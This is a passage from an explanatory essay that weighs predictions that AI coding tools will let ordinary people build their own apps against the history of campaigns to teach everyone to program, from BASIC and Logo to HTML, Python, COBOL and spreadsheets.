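# Will Everyone Build Their Own Apps? The Forecast and the Record of "Everyone Will Learn to Code"

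## What the forecast says and what would make it true

Since 2023, technology executives, investors and programmers have predicted that artificial intelligence will let ordinary people make their own software. Earlier generations heard that everyone would learn BASIC, HTML or Python. Making an app used to mean writing code, the exact instructions that a computer follows, or paying someone else to write it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce working code from a description in plain English. In the boldest version of the prediction, people stop buying most of their apps and describe their own instead. In the mildest, anyone who wants to make an app will be able to. Some versions would be much easier to achieve than others.

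### From a description to a running app

In *Personal Software*, the programmer Lee Robinson, writing as leerob, describes how he and his wife wanted to track their new baby's sleeping and eating. They had no use for user profiles, badges or subscription tiers, so it made sense to build their own app. An app like that, made for one household and not for sale, is personal software.

A parent could have done most of this decades ago in a spreadsheet, with one column for when the baby fell asleep, another for when she woke, and a formula that subtracts the first from the second. That already counts as end-user programming, in which people whose job is something else make software mainly for their own use. The parent also runs into some of the problems programmers face. For a sleep from 22:40 to 02:10, the formula gives minus twenty and a half hours, and the parent has to work out how to allow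 for midnight.

In vibe coding, the parent describes the app to an AI and ignores the code. She might ask for one button to press when the baby falls asleep, another for when the baby wakes, and a running total for the past day. She tries the app, notices that the night's sleep comes out negative, tells the AI in a sentence, and tries the next version. The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, defines the practice similarly and adds that people with no knowledge of programming can do it. The name comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, who in February 2025 described a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change unread and pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the errors.

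People use the term loosely. Fowler complains that it now also covers professionals who have an AI write all their code and then review it carefully. Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues note in *Good Vibrations* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 Reddit and LinkedIn comments and 11 interviews with practitioners, that the term has no agreed definition. Karpathy, in a reply that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, admitted that he rarely goes "full out" and that he looks at the code more often than not. Only the narrow sense matters for a parent who can't read code, because she judges the app by running it.

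Karpathy was still copying those error messages back to the AI by hand. A coding agent is an AI system that handles the errors itself. It writes a program, runs it, reads any error, changes the code and runs it again, over many steps and with no person in between. Examples include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called Claude Code the first convincing demonstration of such an agent. An agent could test the sleep tracker with a made-up night, get a negative number and fix the arithmetic before the parent saw anything. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

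A program that runs on one laptop is still not much use to two tired parents, who need a single log and an app they can both open on their phones. An app builder is a hosted product that also handles this. Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* describes how a Replit user types a sentence and an agent designs, writes, tests and hosts the result. Albergotti (2025) reported in *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will change* that this agent had turned Replit from a company for software developers into one for people who know very little about coding. Other builders make apps for particular devices. Glaze, which the software company Raycast opened to everyone in July 2026, produces Mac apps that sit in the dock and work offline. Wabi makes small apps on a phone, and the venture-capital firm a16z, which has invested in it, says that users can "prompt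 an app into existence". Older no-code tools, which used forms and blocks, had much the same aim.

### Who is making the prediction

In early 2023 Karpathy posted that the hottest new programming language was English. Almost four million people viewed the post, according to *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus. Karpathy joined OpenAI a few weeks later. In his later post on vibe coding, Karpathy, an expert programmer, described his own side projects and called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Neither post was really a forecast. He became more definite later, and by December 2025 he was calling programming "something anyone can do". In February 2026, gu-log's *This Morning, Karpathy Wanted to Exercise* (2026) reports, he called the app store "an increasingly outdated concept" and expected "highly custom, ephemeral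 apps" to replace it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the strongest claim. According to Nvidia's own account, he told an audience in Dubai on 12 February 2024 that "everybody in the world is now a programmer". The date comes from the organisers' page for the session, the World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024). Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, so it gains from nearly any growth in the use of AI.

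Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, told Product Hunt, a site where companies launch new products, "Our mission is to create a billion software creators." Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers* traces this ambition back more than a decade, to before the technology existed. In March 2026 investors put $400 million into Replit at a valuation of $9 billion, three times its valuation six months earlier. The phone maker Nothing used the same figure in February 2026, when it released a tool that makes phone widgets from a description. TrendWatching records its slogan as "one billion apps for one billion people".

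Programmers writing for other programmers tend to be more modest. Robinson expects that "within the next decade, millions of people will be able to create software", starting with designers, marketers and product managers. He compares it to home cooking, and people who cook at home still go to restaurants, perhaps more often than before. Addy Osmani writes in *Personal software* that making one's own software "could become as common as using spreadsheets or presentations". The page is dated January 2018, but one of its examples is a request to an LLM, which suggests a later date.

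The best-known statement of the forecast for a general audience is Paul Ford's essay in the *New York Times* of 18 February 2026. Ford used to run a software consultancy and now helps to build an AI software platform. He asks what would follow if "100 million, or a billion, people" could make whatever software they wanted, but he does not commit himself to the number. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) reprints the passage in *CROSSPOST*. Ford believes that millions of useful programs, "maybe billions", do not exist because the people who need them cannot find the budget. One of his examples is a friend at an immigration nonprofit who has to click through screen after screen to produce a report. He thinks such people could watch some how-to videos and stop waiting for professionals if vibe coding gets "a little bit better, a little more accessible and a ..." (quoted in FlowingData).

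Dated, numbered forecasts are rare, and the two clearest come from people who sell app builders. Thomas Paul Mann, the chief executive of Raycast, gave his in July 2026 in Platformer's *The case for making your own apps*. The journalist Casey Newton asked him to picture the dock on Newton's Mac in three years and guess how much of the software there Newton would have made himself. "Maybe 30 to 50 percent," Mann said, "the stuff that you made to use every day". He expected software from companies to have the smallest share. The rest would come from friends, colleagues, or strangers whose apps Newton had adjusted to suit himself.

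Newton put the same question to Masad later that summer. Masad agreed that "perhaps 50%" of the apps people use in three years will be self-made, but he expects people to use fewer apps, because agents will do more of the work directly. In Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Wabi, predicts that calorie counters, meditation apps, fitness trackers and other small subscription apps will start to disappear once agents have an interface the average person can use. She expects software that people make and share themselves to replace these apps, but gives no date.

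### What would have to happen

These predictions describe different events, which four thresholds help distinguish. The lowest, access, means that most people could build an app if they tried. Researchers could test this by giving an app builder to a cross-section of untrained people and counting how many produce a working app. Trial means that most people have built an app, which a survey can establish. Regular use means that most people routinely build or change software. Counts from a product's logs are better evidence of this than people's recollections. Replacement means that people built most of the software they use. Researchers would have to look at people's devices to check this.

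Each of the first three depends on the one before it, since nobody builds apps routinely without having built one. Replacement is somewhat separate from how often people build. A parent who makes a sleep tracker in one evening and uses it every night for a year has built very little, but her tracker replaces a commercial one for that year. Someone else might tinker with new apps every weekend and still use Gmail and Excel throughout the working week.

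| Speaker | What the speaker predicts | By when | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, December 2025 | Anyone can program by vibe coding | Already true | Access |
| Robinson, undated | Millions of people will be able to create software | Within a decade | Access, for a minority |
| Ford, February 2026 | People can learn to make the software they need, if the tools improve a little | No date | Access |
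| Masad, company mission | A billion people create software | No date | Trial, for a minority |
| Osmani, page dated January 2018 | Making software could be as common as using spreadsheets | No date | Regular use |
| Kuyda, 2026 | Homemade and shared apps displace small subscription apps | No date | Replacement, for some kinds of app |
| Mann, July 2026 | 30 to 50 percent of the software on a Mac is self-made | About 2029 | Replacement, or just short of it |
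| Masad, summer 2026 | Fewer apps, perhaps half of them self-made | About 2029 | Replacement, or just short of it |
| Huang, February 2024 | Everybody is a programmer | Already true | None |

Several of these are smaller than they sound. A billion software creators would be about one person in eight, so Masad could complete his mission and still fall far short of the trial threshold. Robinson's "millions" may already be true, since Masad reckons that 0.5 percent of humanity, or about 40 million people, has always had access to making software. Robinson surely means millions more, but he does not say how many.

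Karpathy's "anyone can" could mean that anyone is able to try building an app, or that most people would end up with one that works. Anyone with an internet connection has been able to open an app builder and type for some time. The second meaning is the useful one because it could turn out to be false. Justine Moore wrote in *Most People Can’t Vibe Code. Here’s How We Fix That* (February 2026) that vibe coding had not reached everyday consumers.

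Huang's statement cannot be tested. It was untrue in 2024 if a programmer is someone who writes programs, and nobody in the audience would have taken it literally. If a programmer is anyone who gives a computer an instruction in ordinary language, the statement became true by definition as soon as chatbots appeared, and no survey could disprove it. The slogan of the company Nothing has the same weakness. Masad's billion is a mission without a date, so it can't be proved wrong however long it takes.

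Mann deserves credit for making a forecast that could be proved wrong by the summer of 2029, but anyone who wants to score it must first decide whose apps it covers, how to measure their share, and what counts as a replacement. Newton asked about his own Mac, and a technology journalist who already had several homemade apps on it is not a typical owner. *Platformer*'s headline stretched the answer to "half the software you use", which takes the top of Mann's range and drops the "maybe". On a dock with 20 apps, Mann's range comes to between six and ten homemade ones, but they might be used for a few minutes a day while a web browser is used for hours. Some homemade apps also rely on commercial software. Mann's own to-do list sits on top of Apple's Reminders, and his company's homemade dashboards still draw on commercial services. These apps count as replacements if the measure is icons, but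 they haven't changed the number of companies that Raycast depends on.

Masad also expects people to have fewer apps in total, so someone who goes from forty apps to ten, five of them self-made, would fit his forecast about as well as someone who builds twenty.

### Learning to code, making apps, and having code written

The slogans also treat three different predictions as one: that everyone will learn to code, that everyone will make apps, and that everyone will have code written for them.

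Masad's career covers all three claims. He was a founding engineer at Codecademy, which taught programming online, and by his own account spent 15 years trying to make coding easier. In 2020 he still thought that people would need to learn to code, though less and less. By 2025 he had concluded, painfully, that "you don't need to code anymore". The best-known advocate of a billion software creators has therefore given up the first claim. He still holds to the second, with his forecast of 50 percent self-made apps, but he seems to favor the third. He says AI products for work are all "writing code under the hood" already.

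In a single answer, Huang rejected the first claim but kept its vocabulary. He said Nvidia's job was to create technology "that nobody has to program", and concluded that everybody was a programmer. This makes sense only if "programmer" means a person for whom a machine writes code. Matt Welsh, a director of AI systems at Palantir, has the same meaning in mind in the Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. He compares instructing a computer to asking someone to pick up grapefruit at the shop, without step-by-step directions. In the same article Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes programming books, keeps part of the first claim and argues that people will still need a broad sense of how programming works. Ford's position is between the two. He offers to teach a newcomer to make a complex web app in a few weeks, but he would teach them to direct the AI.

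The claims need different evidence. Enrolment in programming courses is relevant to the first claim but hardly to the second, because a parent can vibe-code a sleep tracker without taking a course. The number of people who use chatbots is relevant mainly to the third. If the parent instead types a week of nap times into a chatbot and asks for the total, the chatbot may well write a few lines of code to add up the hours, run them and discard them. In that case she has caused code to be written, possibly without knowing it, but has not made an app.

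## Predictions that everyone would learn to program, and what happened

In 1961 the computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that all undergraduates should learn to program, just as they already took a writing course. That year Peter Elias, an information theorist at MIT, expected the teaching of programming to die out. He thought students would face "such a natural keyboard and such a natural language" that only specialists would have much left to learn. The literacy scholar Annette Vee describes both positions in *Understanding Computer Programming as a Literacy*.

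Perlis was giving advice, while Elias was making a forecast. If colleges ignored Perlis, that would not make his advice a failed prediction. Many of the sayings that people now remember as failed predictions were also advice, from campaigns that urged everyone to learn to code and offered a course. It is fair to ask whether such a campaign reached its own target, but unfair to count it as a failed forecast.

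Vee thought Elias had been wrong so far, because even a readable language such as Python still required exact, explicit instructions. She was writing before chatbots could produce code. Elias's prediction looks much better now, about sixty years after he made it.

### BASIC at Dartmouth

One day in 1958, Thomas Kurtz, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, took a train to Boston to have his punched cards run at MIT's computer center. He found errors in the printouts on the way home and had to wait two weeks to try again, the historian Joy Lisi Rankin writes in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Back to BASIC*. Kurtz and his colleague John Kemeny set out to eliminate such trips and delays. Students would use terminals that shared one central computer, free of charge, and could correct a mistake within minutes. They would write in BASIC, a new language whose commands resembled plain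 English and school algebra. The first BASIC program ran on 1 May 1964.

Kemeny wrote in a 1972 book that Dartmouth had envisaged "the possibility of millions of people writing their own computer programs", a line quoted in *John G. Kemeny*, an appreciation written after his death. This was a hope recalled afterwards, with no date attached. He described a narrower aim in Datamation's *Dartmouth's Time-Sharing System Captures College, Creates Confidence* (1971), saying that he and Kurtz had worried about thousands who would be able to use computers, rather than 100 students who would get computing jobs.

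They succeeded on campus. Kemeny told Datamation that the college trained more than 85 percent of its freshmen in the first year, and a typical student learned BASIC in two hours. By 1971 nine out of ten undergraduates used the system. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *College Computing*, the mathematics department estimated that 80 percent of undergraduates understood BASIC at its peak. Time's *The Computer Society* reported that more than 96 percent of a graduating class could "use computers", but that didn't necessarily involve programming. A student could also use the system to play a football game that Kemeny had written or to search a database for faculty attitudes to coeducation.

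The 80 percent figure depended on a requirement. Rankin notes that the class of 1968 was the first that had to learn BASIC. Dartmouth showed that most students at a selective college can learn a simple language if the college makes them and pays for the computer, but not that most people would choose to learn one.

Some people did choose to program. In 1967, a Vermont ski instructor wrote a program for ski meets in ten hours. That same year, a college senior needed 50 hours to write a ski-jump scoring program in FORTRAN, an older language for scientists. The comparison is rough because the programs were different, but the instructor is a clear early case of end-user programming. Pupils at schools linked to Dartmouth's computer wrote programs that prepared tax returns and scored sailboat races.

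By the late 1980s, according to *John G. Kemeny*, between 10 and 12 million schoolchildren had learned BASIC. Kemeny had expected millions of people to learn programming, and they had, if a course at school counts. But the slow progress of programming education made him furious, and in the 1980s he and Kurtz went back to work on an improved version of the language.

Kemeny was also wrong about how computers would reach the home. In 1971 he expected people to have home terminals connected to a distant central computer, though he thought these would not be common until 1990, and he doubted that small computers could offer a simple enough language. Four years later Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of BASIC for the Altair, an early personal computer. Kemeny's other predictions did better. *Kemeny's Crystal Ball* (Michaelides, 2004) scored nine from his 1972 book and found five hits,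 two misses and two half right. None of the nine was about how many people would program.

### Papert, and the computers that came to school

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had a different reason for teaching children to program. He helped create Logo, a language in which a child types commands to steer a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves. To draw an equilateral triangle, the child has the turtle go forward and turn, three times. Most children first try a turn of 60 degrees, the angle inside the triangle, and get half a hexagon. Working out why the turn must be 120 degrees teaches them geometry they have a use for. Schools at the time mostly used computers to drill pupils. Papert wanted to reverse this, and wrote in his 1980 book *Mindstorms*, "In my vision, the child programs the computer".

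Much of what Papert said was advocacy. "Every child should have a computer like an Apple II," he told Education Week (1983). He estimated that a computer sold at its manufacturing cost would add no more than $1,000 to the $30,000 that New York City spent on a pupil's schooling. Papert and Solomon had argued in *Twenty Things to do with a computer* (1971) that giving every child access to a computer would lower the price enough to make that access affordable.

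Papert did make one forecast. In *Redefining Childhood*, an essay reprinted by the Daily Papert, he assumed that programming would blend into everything else children did with computers, so nobody would think to ask "will people actually program the computers or just use canned programs". People kept asking that question for the next forty years. The chatbot that adds up a baby's naps is closer to what he described than most classrooms of the 1980s were.

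Papert was right that schools would get computers. The share of American schools with computers for teaching rose from about 18 percent in 1981 to almost 96 percent in 1986, according to the OTA, the research office that advised Congress on technology. Education Week (1986) reported that the number of states with guidelines for computer literacy had risen from six to 26 in two years. Nine of the 26 required specific courses, which usually included BASIC, Logo or Pascal.

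The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, then checked what they had learned. The plan was to test programming in one of those three languages, as well as applications such as word processing (Education Week, 1984). The results came out in April 1988. *‘Computer Competence’ Still Rare Among Students* (Rothman, 1988) reported that relatively few students knew much about programming or applications, although most liked computers and wanted more time on them.

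This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 10 million children who had learned BASIC, unless that figure includes children who once typed in a ten-line program and soon forgot it, as it probably does. The OTA also counted just over a million computers in public schools, which had about 40 million pupils. *Getting to know computers, sort of, in America's schools*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that roughly 30 percent of the students in the assessment had a computer at home, and that more than half of those said they had learned most of what they knew about computers there.

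The OTA described how many schools were by then moving from teaching programming to using computers as a tool in every subject. So the low scores partly reflect poor teaching and scarce machines, and partly schools' decision to give up on teaching programming, which was already under way.

During that period, the share of college freshmen who planned to become programmers or systems analysts fell by more than half in two years, Education Week reported. The drop was bad news for employers, but it doesn't show that fewer people were learning to program, because someone can learn without wanting to do it for a living.

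Britain's best-known computer literacy campaign reached people at home as well as at school. The BBC commissioned a computer from Acorn to accompany its television programs about computing, and the BBC Micro went on sale at the end of 1981. The campaign did not promise that every viewer would become a programmer. But the computer started up in the programming language BASIC, so even a child who only wanted to play a game had to type a command to load it, and could type a few lines of a program just as easily. Later home computers started up with icons to click, and most owners never saw a programming language.

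### Ershov's second literacy

Andrei Ershov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, went further than Kemeny or Papert and got a government to act on the idea. In 1981 he called programming "the second literacy". *Andrei Ershov and the Soviet Information Age* (Afinogenov, 2013) traces how he arrived at the phrase. In 1972 Ershov had compared a good programmer to a literate man in the sixteenth century, when literacy was a rare privilege. After personal computers appeared, he argued that cheap computers would need a public that could program, just as printed books had needed one that could read.

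The comparison between coding and reading is weak in one respect, because a finished program, unlike a book, can be very useful to someone who never learned the skill needed to write it or read its code.

Ershov first tried to bring programming into schools gradually. By 1985 he had decided this had failed, and he appealed to the Politburo, which ordered a national program that March. A course in informatics began that autumn for every ninth and tenth grade in the country. The Soviet Union had far too few computers, so most schools taught the course without any, and pupils wrote out algorithms (step-by-step procedures) on paper. Interest fell by 80 percent once pupils discovered this.

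The shortage makes the Soviet course a poor test of Ershov's idea, but it wasn't the course's only problem. Afinogenov reports that pupils in schools with computer labs lost interest too, though health guidelines allowed them only 20 minutes a week at the screen. Officials and other scientists also attacked the course's aim. In December 1986 the commission in charge of it argued that most school-leavers would use computers rather than program them, if they encountered them at all, and that computers were becoming easier to use, "thus requiring fewer programming skills". The computer scientist S. S. Lavrov admitted that he would have proposed a similar course a short time before, but ready-made programs for office workers had changed his mind.

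Ershov replied that no push-button program could replace the creative part of the work. The 1988 edition of the textbook cut the section on algorithms by half, and he died that December. His critics' forecast proved more accurate than his. Some people did choose to learn programming outside the classroom. A popular science magazine began a series of lessons in June 1985 for readers with programmable calculators, and another such magazine later invited its readers to make Tetris run on them.

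### Why people learned HTML, and why they stopped

In the 1990s large numbers of people started writing something like code without any government requiring it. They wrote HTML, the notation that marks which words on a web page are a heading or a link and where a picture goes. Someone who wanted a page about her choir in 1996 typed the text into a plain file and put short tags in angle brackets around anything that needed formatting. If she liked the background on someone else's page, she could open its HTML from a menu in her browser and copy the line. If she made a mistake, the browser usually showed the rest of the page anyway. Once she uploaded the file to her internet provider, or to a free host such as GeoCities, anyone online could read it.

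She had learned HTML because she wanted her own website and there was no easier way to get one. Updating it was more tedious. For each new concert she had to open the file, add the date, move the previous one to another page, fix the links and upload everything again.

Blogging services did this work for her. On Blogger, which opened in 1999, she could type into a box and press a button, and the software produced the HTML, dated the entry and filed the older ones. Social networks then helped people see what she posted, which HTML had never done. On Facebook, which opened in 2004, her friends could see the news about the concert without remembering to visit her page. Facebook gave everybody much the same layout, but Myspace, which opened in 2003, still let people paste in code to change how their profiles looked, so some teenagers went on learning a little.

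More people than ever were now publishing online, and fewer of them needed HTML to do it. Someone looking at all the home pages in 1998 could have predicted fairly accurately that everyone would soon have a place on the web, but would have been badly wrong to predict that everyone would soon write HTML.

### Python for everybody

Guido van Rossum, who designed the programming language Python, wanted people to have a general language, and he did not think HTML met that need. *Computer Programming for Everybody* (1999), a proposal for funding from the American defense research agency DARPA, groups HTML with the dials on a microwave oven. Both work well for their one purpose but allow almost no freedom outside it. A keypad is the best way to dial a number, van Rossum wrote, but the phone's owner cannot make it try several numbers until a friend answers unless the manufacturer has provided for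 it.

In the proposal, van Rossum asked, "What would the world look like if users could program their own computer?" His answer was part plan and part forecast. Elementary schools would teach programming "in the not-so-distant future", alongside reading and arithmetic, and the lessons would go beyond drawing with Logo's turtle to serious programming. Millions of people would then be able to change the software they used, leading to "the abundant availability of personalized software". Office workers would improve their own programs and share the changes with colleagues. One of van Rossum's slides from October 1999 is titled "Everybody a Programmer!", 24 years before Jensen Huang said much the same.

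To reach this goal, van Rossum proposed better tools for beginners, teaching materials and a community of users, all built around Python. He also expected many of the new programmers to program badly. A beginner might hesitate to reprogram a toaster if a small mistake could set the house on fire, so the tools would need safeguards and a reliable way to undo changes.

Van Rossum reported that DARPA's first grant paid for the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs for two years. That was too little to make the whole population literate in code. Python itself still grew from a community he put at 20,000 programmers in 1999 into one of the most widely used languages in the world and a common choice for beginners' courses.

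Van Rossum's forecast about software was less accurate. Most people with a smartphone install finished apps from a store and have no practical way to change how those apps work. Sellers of app builders now promise abundant personalized software without the schooling he thought it would take.

### Code Year and the plumbing argument

In January 2012 Codecademy, Amjad Masad's former employer, promoted learning to program as a New Year's resolution. People who signed up for its Code Year received a weekly lesson by email, and Michael Bloomberg, then the mayor of New York, publicly promised to learn. The writer Douglas Rushkoff had already coined the slogan "Program, or be programmed", which *Responding to the Coding Crisis* quotes at the start. It was a warning about what would happen to people who didn't learn, with no estimate of how many would. The number of sign-ups in January would also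 be a poor guide to how many people learned, because joining took only an email address and free online courses commonly lose most of the people who start them.

In May, Jeff Atwood, a programmer who had co-founded the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, objected to the campaign in a Coding Horror post, *Please Don’t Learn to Code*. He asked how knowing Java would make Bloomberg a better mayor. He argued that reading, writing and basic mathematics help in almost any job, while programming is more like plumbing, very important work that most people can leave to somebody else. He also thought the campaign had the order wrong, because people should work out what their problem is before asking whether code would solve it. "You should be learning to write as little code as possible," he wrote, though he allowed that people might learn just enough to recognize when code could help.

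Replies to Atwood soon followed. *Please learn to code* (2012) argued that coding was an essential skill for people surrounded by code and the machines that run it. Sweigart (2012), in *A Modest Proposal*, pretended to agree with Atwood and warned that people would die if an amateur copied the game Angry Birds. The satire is fair, since a bad program that someone writes for fun usually harms nobody. A reader of Atwood's follow-up, *So You Want to be a Programmer* (Coding Horror, 2012), objected that those who wanted people to learn to code were not asking them to become programmers. This answers a good part of Atwood's case, because several of his complaints were about unqualified people looking for programming jobs.

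Scott Hanselman took up the plumbing comparison in *Please Learn to Think about Abstractions*. When his wife lost her wedding ring down the drain, he wasn't a plumber but knew roughly what was under the sink, so he opened the trap and got the ring back. He concluded that people should know a little about how the things they use work, even if a mayor doesn't need to code. The story supports Atwood's argument almost as well, because Hanselman recovered the ring without taking a course in plumbing.

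Hanselman's other example was the judge in a lawsuit between Oracle and Google, who learned some Java during the case and could then tell a lawyer that a disputed piece of code was trivial. But the judge said in the same exchange that he had already programmed a lot in other languages, so his example supports the value of long experience more than the value of a few evening lessons.

Atwood and his critics argued about whether learning to code is worth the trouble, which did not require them to predict how many people would do it.

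### An hour for every pupil

Code.org, a non-profit supported by Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, started in 2013 and took the campaign into schools. Vee found its website full of quotations that called coding a matter of "civil rights" and the "4th literacy". That December, Code.org ran the first Hour of Code, in which pupils followed a one-hour tutorial, often by dragging blocks of instructions into order. It soon counted tens of millions of participants. The campaign was a great success by its own measure, which was participation in the one-hour tutorial. But a pupil could finish the tutorial without being able to write the simplest program alone, and one who took part every December could be counted several times.

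Vee argues that a skill becomes a literacy when everyday life depends on it and most people have it. By that definition, coding was not yet a literacy, because everyday life already depended on code but few people could write it. She does not take this as proof that most people never will. In Britain, written documents became central to government and trade centuries before most people could read them. This is the best reason not to dismiss Ershov's comparison after only a few decades. But people who couldn't read in those centuries had to find someone to read for them, whereas software has become easier to use without any knowledge of code.

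How many people can program after all these efforts is hard to know. Masad's estimate of 0.5 percent of humanity is a rough guess, and he sells an alternative to learning to code. Still, the true share would have to be a hundred times his estimate for half the world to be able to program.

In September 2014, a new national curriculum in England required local-authority schools to teach programming from the age of five. The youngest pupils write and correct simple programs, and those aged 11 to 14 use at least two programming languages. This is close to what van Rossum had in mind, but it is a legal requirement for schools rather than a prediction about adults. The children who entered their first year under the curriculum are now 17 or 18, so it is too early to know how many of them will write programs at 30.

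Experts disagree about whether people leaving school now should learn to code at all. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says that telling people not to bother is some of the worst career advice ever given. "As coding becomes easier, more people should code, not fewer!" he writes in *Learn the Language of Software*. Ng had failed to get good pictures out of an image generator, but a collaborator who had studied art history got much better ones because he knew the words for what he wanted. For this reason, Ng thinks that people who know some code will have the same advantage when they ask an AI for software.

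## Predictions that new tools would let people make software without programmers

In the mid-1950s Grace Hopper, who led programming at the maker of the UNIVAC computer, found that many business customers were uncomfortable with mathematical symbols. She thought they should be able to instruct a computer in English words, and her team built a language called FLOW-MATIC to let them. The campaigns for BASIC, Logo and Python asked people to learn programming, whereas Hopper and her successors hoped better tools would leave people little to learn. Their predictions are a closer precedent for today's, because people can describe an app to an AI without first taking a course.

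### COBOL and the end of the programmer

In May 1959 computer makers and some of their largest customers met at the Pentagon to plan a common language for business. They wanted it to use simple English so that more people could state problems to a computer. The resulting language, COBOL, borrowed heavily from FLOW-MATIC. A parent tracking a baby's sleep could have written SUBTRACT FELL-ASLEEP FROM WOKE-UP GIVING SLEEP-LENGTH, and almost anyone could guess what the line does. But it gives the wrong answer for a sleep that runs past midnight. The parent would also have had to specify how many digits each number could have and what the program should do when the records ran out.

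Businesses used COBOL for payrolls and bank accounts for decades, but programmers wrote nearly all the code. COBOL's English words made programs easier to read and opened the job to people who were not mathematicians, but someone still had to think of details such as what a program should do at midnight.

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, thought the occupation of programmer might disappear. In a 1960 essay about the corporation of 1985, he wrote that it was far more likely to become extinct than all-powerful. Taken literally, this is a modest claim because it only compares two outcomes, and neither happened. He also wrote, in a line that Andrew Ng quotes in *Learn the Language of Software*, "More and more, computers will program themselves." In one sense they already did, because a compiler turned each line of COBOL into many machine instructions that a programmer would once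 have written by hand. Companies responded by hiring more programmers. Ng uses the quotation to show how badly such predictions age, though coding agents have made Simon look less wrong than he did for the first sixty years.

### Fourth-generation languages

By the early 1980s a manager who wanted a new report from the company's computer might wait months for the data-processing department to write it. James Martin, a consultant who had worked at IBM, thought managers and clerks could do much of this work themselves. He wrote in *Application development without programmers* (1982) that little had changed in 20 years but that "now a new wave is crashing in".

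Vendors used the name "fourth-generation languages" for languages in which the user states the result and the software works out the steps. The first generation was the computer's own numeric code, the second replaced the numbers with short abbreviations, and the third included COBOL. To list every customer who owed more than $1,000, a COBOL programmer had to write instructions to open the file, read a record, check the amount, print the name and go back for the next record. In a fourth-generation language, the whole request might take two lines. The market-research firm INPUT (1983) projected how much use of these languages would grow by 1985 and how much computing power companies would need after switching.

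The languages were good at this kind of request. The best known of those still in use is SQL, which most large databases use. Its designers at IBM wrote in 1974 that they intended it for accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners. Some accountants write SQL, but programmers and data analysts write most of it. A billing system is also much harder to describe than a list of debtors, because someone has to decide what happens when a customer pays half an invoice and disputes the rest.

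Martin's title went further than his preface, where he wrote that the new languages would change the whole fabric of data processing and that programmers would instinctively resist some of the methods. Some surely did, but resistance is a convenient explanation for slow adoption, because it can be offered whether or not the tools were good enough.

The growing number of programmers does not show that Martin was wrong, because an accountant can produce her own reports while her employer hires more programmers for other work. The growth does refute the prediction that programmers would disappear.

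### HyperCard and Visual Basic

Starting in August 1987, Apple included the program HyperCard with every new Macintosh. Its creator, Bill Atkinson, meant it for people who were not programmers. They made on-screen "cards" with text, pictures and buttons, and linked each button to another card. A teacher could make a quiz about birds without writing any code. To make it keep score, she could add a few lines in HyperCard's own language, in which "go to next card" was a valid instruction.

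Teachers and hobbyists made a great many of these "stacks", and the small company Cyan used HyperCard to build *Myst*, one of the best-selling computer games of the 1990s. It is much harder to know how many ordinary owners made anything, since HyperCard came with their Macs. Apple later charged for the full version and shipped new Macs with a version that mainly played other people's stacks. It stopped selling HyperCard in 2004. Apple's decisions explain at least part of HyperCard's decline, so the decline is weak evidence that people didn't want to build software.

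Microsoft released Visual Basic in 1991. Its users drew a window with the mouse, placed buttons and boxes on it, and wrote some BASIC for what each button should do. Creating a window had previously taken pages of code, so Visual Basic saved professionals a lot of time, and they adopted it in large numbers. Amateurs used it too, but they still had to write the BASIC. In 2002 Microsoft replaced it with a version closer to the languages professionals used.

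Microsoft had also put a form of Visual Basic inside its spreadsheet program, Excel. In SERP's *Survey on Spreadsheet Usage* (2006), from a research project at Dartmouth's business school, 25 percent of 1,597 respondents used this form of Visual Basic at work. People who answer a survey about spreadsheets are probably keener on them than most office workers, so the share among all office workers was likely lower.

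### The spreadsheet

The spreadsheet came closest to letting people make software without programmers. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in January 1983 and, according to the US Census Bureau, won acclaim as the first "killer application", a program good enough to justify buying a computer. Microsoft (1996) counted more than 30 million Excel users.

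A manager planning next year's budget could enter expected sales in one spreadsheet cell and write formulas for costs, tax and profit in others. If she lowered the sales figure, the spreadsheet immediately updated every total that depended on it. On paper, she would have had to recalculate them all by hand, and if she asked the data-processing department for a program, she had to wait behind other requests.

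In *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development* (1990), Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist, and James Miller called spreadsheets the only widely used programming environment for non-programmers. They worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories and interviewed 11 spreadsheet users. One of them, a semi-retired engineer in his seventies named Louis, used Lotus 1-2-3 to analyze test data from radar designs. He also used it as his word processor and had no other experience with computers.

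The interviews suggest several reasons why people like Louis persisted. They could make something useful with little work, see the numbers change as soon as they altered a formula, and ignore the advanced features until they wanted them. *The spreadsheet interface*, a companion paper, adds that a spreadsheet offers a small set of operations suited to one kind of task and a grid that shows the data. COBOL was far more powerful, but its users had to imagine the data while they wrote instructions for it.

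Typing a guest list into a spreadsheet column isn't end-user programming, which requires writing at least one formula. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many spreadsheet users write formulas. A little over half of the spreadsheets in the collection made public after the energy company Enron collapsed contain a formula. But those files came from one company's email, and the person who sent a file may not have written its formulas.

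### How many end-user programmers?

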